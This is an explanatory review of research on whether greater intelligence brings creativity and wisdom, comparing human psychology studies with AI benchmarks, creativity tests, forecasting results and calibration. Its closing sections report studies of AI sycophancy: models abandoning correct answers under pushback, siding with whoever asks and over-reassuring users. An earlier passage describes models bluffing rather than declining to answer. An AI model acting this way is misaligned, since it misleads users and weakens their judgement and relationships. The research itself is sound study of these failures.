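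With correlations this low, many highly creative people do not have exceptional IQs. An article on The Creativity Post claims that choosing children for gifted programmes by IQ excludes 70 to 80% of the most creative. It cites the Nobel Prize winners William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as innovators such a test would miss. The 70 to 80% figure is plausible, because if the correlation is 0.2, choosing the top fifth of children by IQ would miss about 72% of the top fifth in creativity, while choosing at random would miss 80%.

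### Whether intelligence stops mattering above a threshold

According to the long-standing threshold hypothesis, intelligence helps creativity only up to a certain level, often put at an IQ of 120. If this were true of minds in general, making an AI much more intelligent than people might not make it any more creative.

Kim found correlations between intelligence and creativity of 0.24 below an IQ of 120 and 0.20 above it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In 2013 Emanuel Jauk and colleagues tested 297 people and statistically estimated the threshold above which intelligence no longer predicts creativity, instead of fixing it at 120. The threshold varied with the measure of creativity. It was about 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for producing two original ideas and 120 for producing many. They found no threshold for creative achievement, which kept rising with intelligence.

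Later results conflict:

- Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, tested 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13 and found thresholds of 109 for the number and variety of ideas and 117 for their originality.
- *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* describes a study with the opposite pattern, in which reasoning ability went with creativity among people of high IQ but not among people of average IQ.
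- *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* applied three statistical methods to two samples and found no good evidence of a threshold.

Even if a threshold were confirmed, intelligence could still matter above it. According to *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, the criteria that Jauk and colleagues used required the link between intelligence and creativity to be positive below the threshold and significantly weaker above it, but the link did not have to disappear. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* describes a related idea as increasingly influential, that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creativity. People with low intelligence would then rarely be very creative, while people with high intelligence might or might not be.

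The best evidence against a ceiling comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed gifted American children for decades. In 2008 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,586 people who, by age 13, had scored in the top 1% for their age on the mathematics part of the SAT, a college entrance exam. More than 25 years later, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to hold a patent or have published a scientific paper, even among people with the same level of degree. On an IQ scale the top 1% begins at about 135, well above the proposed threshold.

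An earlier report on 2,409 participants by the same researchers found that the kind of ability mattered as well as the amount. Children who were better at mathematics than at verbal tasks tended to achieve in science and technology, while those who were better at verbal tasks tended to achieve in writing and the humanities. If AI followed the same pattern, a system whose developers mainly improved its mathematics would become more inventive in technical fields first.

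Creativity therefore seems to keep rising with intelligence as far up as psychologists can measure. This supports the idea that a more intelligent AI would be more creative, but the typical gain in people is small.

### Intelligence and wisdom in people

Psychologists measure wisdom either with questionnaires, in which people describe themselves, or by having raters score what people say about a dilemma. Questionnaires can mislead because a foolish person may feel wise. Mengxi Dong, Nic Weststrate and Marc Fournier combined thirty years of studies that used either method. With both methods, people who scored higher on wisdom tended to be more open to new experience and to report greater well-being. Intelligence was not among the traits linked to wisdom on both kinds of measure.

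Igor Grossmann's studies show that wisdom does not always rise with general ability. In 2010 he and his colleagues asked Americans of different ages to read about conflicts between groups or individuals and predict what would happen next. Older people were more likely to consider several points of view, allow for compromise and admit the limits of their knowledge, even though they did worse on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The study compared the age groups at one time, so the results may partly reflect the eras in which people grew up. In 2013 the researchers found that people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, whereas intelligence had no link with well-being.

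Wise reasoning also varies within the same person. Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own, but the gap closed when they thought about their own problem as if it were happening to someone else. Intelligence can't explain the difference, because nobody's intelligence changed during the experiment.

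Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak studied a failure of wisdom called myside bias, the tendency to seek out and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. Many more students wanted to ban the car when it was a German model on American roads than when it was an American model on German roads. More intelligent students were about as biased as the rest, and the researchers' 2013 review found the same in many other kinds of test. This may be because intelligent people are also better at finding arguments for what they want to believe.

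This is a serious problem for the idea that wisdom follows automatically from intelligence, because wisdom includes taking other viewpoints seriously. However, all these studies cover the ordinary human range of intelligence. Most participants in the bias experiments were also university students, whose intelligence varies less than the general population's, which makes any link harder to detect.

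### A general factor across AI models

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in AI by treating language models like people taking an intelligence test. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models in March 2024, removed near-copies, and compared the remaining 591 on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and academic knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for people.

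Part of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its score depends less on luck. The average correlation fell to 0.63 on the six shortest tests. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human intelligence test, which includes spatial puzzles. But even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, so the general factor was probably stronger in these models than in people.

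Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 179 models and 38 benchmarks to develop the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They gave each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model scores 88% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 12% when it is one unit below. Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't capture everything a model can do, but on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

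The strength of these correlations depends a lot on which models researchers include. If a psychologist tested a group that ranged from toddlers to adults, vocabulary would correlate strongly with arithmetic, and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Krakauer similarly argues that AI models have improved at everything over time, so mixing early and late models creates strong correlations whether or not the abilities depend on each other. The correlations may also arise partly because developers train many models on much the same text and try to improve their scores on the same benchmarks.

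When Krakauer compared only models from the same period, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation in four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024. It accounted for 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The drop would fit a shift towards specialized abilities, but with so few models it could easily be due to chance.

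Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

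The article also finds a second, weaker pattern that is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general level would predict at operating computers and completing office tasks, and worse at mathematics and vision. This matched what Anthropic was thought to be prioritizing, which suggests that its work on some skills did not fully carry over to others. If most abilities are like this, developers would have to work on creativity and wisdom directly, because progress on other abilities would not reliably improve them.

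The benchmarks behind the general factor don't test much creativity or wisdom either. Of those that Ho and colleagues list, one tests creative writing and none is designed to test wisdom or relational skill. Almost all the others have answers that a program can mark. Epoch AI explains that the ECI leaves out benchmarks that rank models by people's votes because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

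### Creativity across AI models

*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search for a general factor of creativity in AI. The study gave 83 models 67 text-based tests, grouped into brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, storytelling, figurative language and humour. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation across the six areas. Models with more general knowledge and better reasoning tended to score higher on this factor, but neither ability fully accounted for it.

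Beaty and colleagues found that creativity was significantly more general in models than in people on five tasks that both had done. A model that does well at one creative task usually does well at the others, while a person who writes good poems may be bad at inventing gadgets.

Some of this uniformity may come from the graders. AI models marked 24 of the benchmarks, and if they all give higher marks to a certain polished style, models that write in that style will score well in every area. Beaty and colleagues corrected for how harsh each grader was, but this would not remove a bias they all shared. They also mention an earlier comparison of 17 models on nine tasks, in which creative performance carried over less well from one area to another.

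Schapiro and colleagues compared each of several creativity benchmarks with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and the results differed widely.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena creative writing | Writing that users prefer | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | Writing that an AI judge prefers | 0.77 |
| Kombine | Useful new combinations of unrelated things | 0.61 |
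| Mazur creative writing | Good stories that include required elements | 0.47 |
| NoveltyBench | Good answers that differ from each other | −0.32 |
| Hivemind | Varied answers to the same request | −0.59 |

More capable models write pieces that people and AI judges prefer, but they repeat themselves more. With a correlation of −0.59 between capability and variety, the more capable of two models would be the more varied only about 30% of the time. GPT-5.4 got the highest score on a test of listing ten words that are as different from each other as possible, but it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 answers. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that beat the average scores of both people and language models on this test, so a high score doesn't require anything most people would call creativity.

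The table suggests that general capability improves the value of creative work more than its novelty. *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance* (2026) argues that this is partly unavoidable, because writing a good story requires command of language, reasoning and the ability to follow a request. Removing every effect of general capability from a creativity score would also remove part of what makes the work good.

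The lack of variety could handicap an AI meant to make discoveries. If a laboratory runs a million copies of a model and they all propose the same few ideas, it gains much less than it would from a million different researchers. Developers may be able to fix this through training or by giving each copy different instructions, but greater capability alone has not brought variety.

### Emotional understanding and judgement across AI models

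There is less evidence about the other abilities. In Samuel Paech's 2023 EQ-Bench, models read a tense conversation and rated how strongly a character would feel various emotions. Their scores correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. So understanding of what people feel seems to have risen almost in step with general knowledge, at least among models of that time. The test doesn't measure how a model would treat those people.

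Multiple-choice tests are even less suited to measuring wisdom. One of the 12 tests used by Ilić and Gignac combined questions on business ethics, philosophy and international law. Across the 591 models, scores on it correlated at 0.98 with those on a test of health knowledge and at 0.99 with those on a mixture of trivia, computer security and marketing. The test evidently measured how much a model knew about ethics, and a model that knows a lot about ethics can still give bad advice.

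### What carries over from people to machines

The weak correlations in people may understate what a very large gain in intelligence would do, because people differ from each other much less than AI models do. If a group's intelligence varied four times as widely as that of ordinary people, and a given difference in intelligence still went with the same difference in divergent thinking, the correlation would rise from 0.25 to about 0.72. That is within the range of the creative-writing figures for AI models. Creativity could therefore appear to follow general ability more closely in models than in people largely because the models tested varied more in ability.

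A weak link between intelligence and creativity would mean that creativity rises much more slowly. With a correlation of 0.25, each 15 points of IQ go with an average gain of a quarter of a standard deviation in divergent thinking. If that continued indefinitely, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be two and a half above it in divergent thinking. It would be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, but about one person in 160 would match or beat it at divergent thinking. Nobody knows whether the link would hold, strengthen, weaken or vanish so far beyond the human range.

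Abilities also go together for different reasons in people and in AI models. In people, this is partly because the same genes, childhood health and schooling affect many abilities at once, and no one can enormously improve a child's arithmetic while leaving the rest unchanged. Developers can come much closer to doing that with a model by giving it millions of extra mathematics exercises after its initial training and none in comforting the bereaved. Correlations found when models improved mainly by learning from more text may therefore be a poor guide to models that improve mainly through such exercises.

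Changing one thing about a model and measuring the effect gives better evidence than comparing different models. Beaty and colleagues found that telling a model to be creative raised its creativity scores far more than letting it reason before answering. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) tested a method for improving models' reasoning and found that their creative writing, as graded by a Claude model, stayed about the same or got slightly better. Better reasoning did not harm creativity in these tests, but improved it little.

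## Controlled experiments on AI creativity

Researchers compare AI with people by giving both the same creative task and scoring the results the same way. Leading models usually do at least as well as the average person, but the most creative people still beat them on most tests. Models also repeat themselves much more than a group of people would.

### How the tests work

In the alternative uses task, people list unusual uses for a brick. Human raters, or a program trained on human ratings, score the answers for originality. The usual instructions allow silly and impractical ideas. Models may also have an unfair advantage. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, suspect that the task is so common in training data that models' scores are too high.

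The divergent association task asks for ten words that are as different from each other as possible. A program works out how similar each of the 45 pairs is, based on how the words occur together in an enormous body of text, and then calculates:

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity)

An average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) give "rosemary" and "prickle" as an example of a more distant pair than "shoes" and "soccer" in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*. The scoring is quick and needs no human judge, but it measures novelty and not value, because nobody has to use the words for anything.

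Researchers can score a story in much the same way, by averaging the distances between its words. For stories by people, this score correlates strongly with readers' ratings of creativity. However, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues point out in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026) that a writer can express a new idea in closely related words, and that the measure may not work equally well on AI writing.

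Blind expert ratings cover more of what people mean by creativity. An expert can judge whether a story is good as well as whether it is unusual, and can't favour human work because they don't know who wrote it. But experts are expensive and often disagree. When they rate a research proposal, they also have to guess whether the idea would work.

### Average people and the most creative people

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared the ten-word lists of 100,000 people with those of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is at about the 79th percentile, so at least a fifth of people outscored even the best model's average.

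The gap between the most creative people and the models is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers identified the most creative people by their scores on this same test, so the top tenth includes some who scored well by luck, whereas each model's score is an average over 500 lists. A user who could pick out a model's best answers would get better results than this average.

GPT-4's haikus and film synopses also scored lower than those of human writers on the measure based on distances between words. Those writers were probably more skilled than the general population. The human haikus may also have scored higher because they departed from the traditional imagery of nature more than GPT-4's did.

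Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in February and March 2025 and found no evidence that models had become more creative since 2023. On the ten-word task, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged the 43rd percentile of human scores, whereas an earlier study had put GPT-4 at about the 83rd. But Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3 and Grok beta averaged about the 82nd percentile, so the best models did about as well as GPT-4 had.

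All 14 models beat the average person on the alternative uses task. Their originality averaged 3.67, compared with 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023. Haase and colleagues could not rule out that this difference was due to chance, but their comparison used only five objects. The difference is quite large, and a bigger test might have confirmed it. Their results are therefore weak evidence that AI creativity had peaked.

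They also report that only 3 of the models' 1,061 alternative-uses scores, or 0.28%, reached the top tenth of human scores, and calculate that people are about 36 times as likely to produce such standout ideas. However, each score seems to cover a list of uses, since the models wrote up to 100 at a time. If so, the figure doesn't measure how often a model has one brilliant idea among many ordinary ones.

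Newer tests do not settle the question. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, and compared creativity with the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Larger models did better on the ten-word task, but with diminishing returns. According to their formula, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds about 8.5 points, and going to 100 billion adds another 2.8. Beyond that the predicted score falls, but they fitted a type of curve that has to bend down somewhere, so the fall may not be real. They found diminishing returns for film synopses too.

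Zhuo and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas Haase and colleagues compared models from different dates. Developers can improve a model without making it bigger. Zhuo and colleagues had to rely on estimates of the size of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but leaving those models out did not change the result. Their findings suggest that developers can't make models much more creative just by making them larger.

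Other comparisons with people disagree:

- GPT-4 gave more original and more detailed answers than people on three divergent-thinking tasks in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*.
- *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found that leading models matched the average person at word association, but the best person scored 0.850 and the best model 0.825.
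- In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), people did worse than every model at combining ideas. They found a factually correct association 22% of the time, compared with 59% for the models.

*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) suggests that such contradictions come from differences in method. One important difference is probably how much a test rewards knowledge. People lost to the models at combining ideas mainly because they often failed to find any valid connection, and a model trained on most of the internet has many more facts to connect. The model has a smaller advantage when the test rewards only unusual answers.

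### Research ideas before and after testing

A short test of divergent thinking is very different from scientific work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others rated human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The raters judged the AI ideas significantly more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones.

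The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one randomly assigned idea. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from the AI. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores, out of 10, for these 43 ideas before and after they were carried out.

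| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. With only 43 ideas, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance, so the safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their advantage.

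The main reason is that the first reviewers read only proposals and had to imagine the results. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". The later reviewers could see whether the method worked. One AI proposal was a way to make models more empathetic, and a reviewer noted that it did little better than asking the models for empathy. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the first reviewers had rarely mentioned.

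The researchers who carried out the ideas made some changes, but these explain little of the drop in scores. They altered about three experimental details per idea in both groups and left the proposed methods alone. Six AI ideas had called for human evaluators, sometimes including native speakers of several languages, which had helped make at least one of the ideas exciting. The researchers replaced the evaluators with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, scores for the AI ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

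The selection process may also have contributed. A system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps the most attractive will tend to keep some that look better than they are, and the human researchers chose from far fewer. Across the study, an idea's score before testing poorly predicted its score afterwards, so even experts found it hard to recognize a good idea in advance.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and the experiment covered only new ways of prompting language models, so today's systems might do better. Si and colleagues suggest using experimental results to train AI to produce better ideas.

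### Whether models all give the same answers

Models give similar answers, and people who use them can end up producing similar work. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that stories written with ChatGPT's help were more alike than stories people wrote on their own, even though individual writers benefited.

The best-known evidence on the models themselves comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. It measured how similar the answers were on a scale where randomly paired answers to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, the 50 answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared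 it to a river. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave identical answers.

Training by reward may be part of the cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and many answers got similar average ratings. Reward models, which stand in for human preferences during training, matched people's ratings less well for such answers. They tended to score one answer above others that people liked just as much.

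A grader's small preference can have a large effect when training applies it repeatedly. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to use any of ten metaphors, and each round of training makes the grader's favourite 10% more likely relative to the others. After 50 rounds, the model would use that metaphor about 93% of the time. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which weakens this effect. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether reward training caused the similarity they found. Models may also give similar answers because they learned from the same text, or from text that other models wrote.

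Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the measurements exaggerate how similar AI answers are. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. A metaphor about time as a river and one about time as a thief express different ideas, but they can score above 0.8 for similarity. In a reanalysis of the original data, 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

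Schaeffer and colleagues also object that the original study did not compare the models' answers with human ones. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, so models that do the same may be copying a human habit. The critics tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them, so they did not use them as a comparison.

The ten-word task provides some of the missing comparison with humans. The word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%. This is the right comparison for a world in which millions of people ask one model for ideas. It isn't quite a fair test of the model, though, because a person with no memory of earlier attempts might also keep giving the same answers.

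### Better prompts and sampling

Users can get more varied answers without retraining a model by raising its temperature, a setting that makes it choose less likely words more often. At the highest temperature that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tried, GPT-4 repeated itself less on the ten-word task, and its average score was higher than 72% of people's. Another sampling method, min-p, did little to reduce the sameness that Jiang and colleagues found. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p has never been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence against other methods.

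Prompts can also help. Haase and colleagues raised models from about the 63rd percentile to the 71st on the alternative uses task by asking for creative ideas instead of practical ones. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, and got more varied wording when they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and they did not measure the metaphors' quality. Prompting therefore makes a model less repetitive but may not produce many new ideas.

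### Fine-tuning and literary quality

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on narrower material, can change its writing more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, 2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers trained in master's programmes in creative writing. All of them wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The readers included 28 people with the same training as the writers and college-educated general readers. They did not know who had written each passage.

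Both groups of readers preferred the AI passages to those by the trained writers once the AI had been fine-tuned on the work of individual authors, and the general readers did so by a wider margin. AI-detection software flagged 3% of the passages from the fine-tuned models, compared with 97% of those from models given only instructions and examples.

This is some of the strongest evidence that AI can equal skilled human writers, at least in short passages. It also suggests that the bland style of ordinary chatbots comes partly from how developers train them, not from a limit on what language models can write. Earlier work, which Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite, had found that AI stories passed tests of creative writing three to ten times less often than professionals' stories.

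However, the experiment tested how well AI could imitate styles that people had already invented. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory rather than transformational creativity, and a system that imitates fifty authors superbly might never develop a style of its own. A 450-word passage also gives little idea of whether the system could sustain a plot or develop a character over a novel.

### Recognizing creativity beyond the human range

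A superintelligence would have to be far more creative than the best people, and most of these tests could not detect that. A model that beat all 100,000 people on the ten-word task would rank first whether its lists were slightly or vastly better than theirs. Its raw score could keep rising for a while, but that would mean little, because Schapiro and colleagues' simple program already beats the human average.

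Blind comparisons by readers could show more, because people can recognize a better story than they could write themselves. If readers chose an AI's novels over those of the best living novelists 95 times out of 100, the AI would have clearly surpassed those novelists by the standards of today's readers. But the choice of readers would matter, since experts and the general public differed in Chakrabarty's experiment.

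Present standards are also a poor test of work that changes them. In 1863, the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Édouard Manet's *Luncheon on the Grass*, now one of the most famous paintings of its century. Judges might likewise give low marks to an AI's most original work because it breaks rules they still accept. AI judges would not solve this problem, since they learn largely from human opinions. They may even make it worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI reviewers of scientific papers pay less attention to novelty than human experts do.

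Testing ideas in practice relies less on taste. If an AI kept proposing methods that experts dismissed but that worked better than anything the experts had found, that would be strong evidence that it was more creative than they were. Researchers could run this experiment in engineering or drug design, where they can measure whether an idea works. For novels and paintings, the nearest equivalent is whether people still value them decades later.

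## Controlled experiments on AI judgement, empathy and persuasion

AI systems now match the best human forecasters, beat most people on tests of emotional understanding, and change strangers' minds more effectively than champion debaters. However, they also give in to users who are wrong. Researchers have barely begun to test whether an AI can keep its commitments to someone over time.

### Advice on life dilemmas

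Johnson and colleagues propose testing an AI's wisdom by giving it the dilemmas that psychologists give to people and scoring the answers in the same way. Most experiments so far have measured something narrower, such as whether readers like a model's advice.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. However, they did not face the dilemmas themselves or experience the consequences of following the advice.

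Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute came closer to testing the results of AI advice. In their 2025 trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, and three-quarters of them later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted with the model about hobbies. The trial shows that people can find advice convincing enough to follow without being measurably better off. That doesn't mean the advice was bad, because a single conversation rarely changes someone's life and the trial had no human advisers for comparison.

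Good judgement also includes recognizing when a choice is hard. *CLASH* (2025) tested whether models could judge high-stakes dilemmas from the viewpoints of people with different values, including people who would be torn. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better than their ordinary counterparts on clear-cut cases but worse on those where the person would be torn, and no model excelled at both. More reasoning may therefore make models too decisive about hard choices.

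An answer that sounds wise is weak evidence that a model would act wisely. A model can imitate a humble, fair-minded adviser fairly easily. So can a person, and someone who writes well about patience may still lose their temper. Acting wisely often means waiting, refusing or disappointing someone, and a written answer to an invented dilemma involves none of these. Better tests compare a model's judgements with what later happens, or observe how it behaves under pressure.

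### Knowing what it does not know

Someone is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before the final stage of training, but less closely afterwards. Training a model to give answers that people like can evidently make it less well calibrated.

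Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the way developers score models also encourages bluffing. If a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know", even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and giving one point for a right answer, none for declining to answer, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If t is 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The expected score for answering when 75% sure is then 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, so answering improves a model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure.

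OpenAI illustrated the problem by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The older model ranks higher if only correct answers count, though most people would rather rely on the newer one.

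Developers can score models this way only where they have an answer key, as they do for obscure facts. Users' judgement is a poor substitute. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people were more confident in a model's answers when its explanations were longer, even though the answers were no more accurate.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tests judgement on events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster can't do well just by being cautious.

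Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, reported in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that, on its own set of questions, AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres.

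A single tournament depends partly on luck, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that makes an AI forecaster, so he has no obvious reason to play down AI's results. But the evidence for AI's success isn't limited to one tournament. Preseen's system had come third in the spring cup, and the Forecasting Research Institute used a separate set of questions.

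It is less clear that the AIs won through better judgement. The same author thinks that AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, because it lacks the sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience. In his view, it makes up for this by doing in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. People use intuition partly because they lack the time for a full analysis, so a machine that has time for one needs less intuition, but only on questions that research can answer.

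Developers can also test an AI forecaster repeatedly on the same past event, giving it only the information available beforehand and changing its instructions between runs. Human forecasters can't practise this way because they can't forget a result they already know.

Advice usually requires conditional forecasts. A widow deciding whether to sell the family house needs to know how she would fare if she sold it and if she kept it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

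Deciding what to ask matters too. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the most advanced systems can write their own questions about the future as well as answer them. A tournament with fixed questions can't measure whether these systems choose the questions a wise person would ask.

### How researchers measure sycophancy

Sycophancy, in AI research, means telling users what they want to hear. It is a direct test of judgement under pressure, because the model often has the right answer and gives it up. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three measures:

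- **Giving way.** The model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers count how often it switches to a wrong answer.
- **Echoing opinions.** The user mentions a political or philosophical view, and the researchers count how often the model agrees with it.
- **Protecting the user's self-image.** The user describes something they did, and the researchers look for excessive reassurance.

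A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, the model has contradicted the user's words but told them what they probably hoped to hear.

The third measure is the closest to everyday advice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models protected users' self-image more than people did, by an average of 45 percentage points. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party was asking. A marriage counsellor who privately told both spouses they were right would not be wise, even if each conversation seemed kind. The same review cites evidence that models are more sycophantic when users sound certain, and that turning a statement into a question reduces sycophancy more than telling the model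 not to be sycophantic.

### How sycophancy affects users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Reddit voters can misjudge a quarrel, but they are unlikely to have been wrong about half of these cases.

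The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI over eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues reported in a 2025 preprint of the study that the sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. It therefore encouraged the self-centred thinking that wisdom is supposed to correct.

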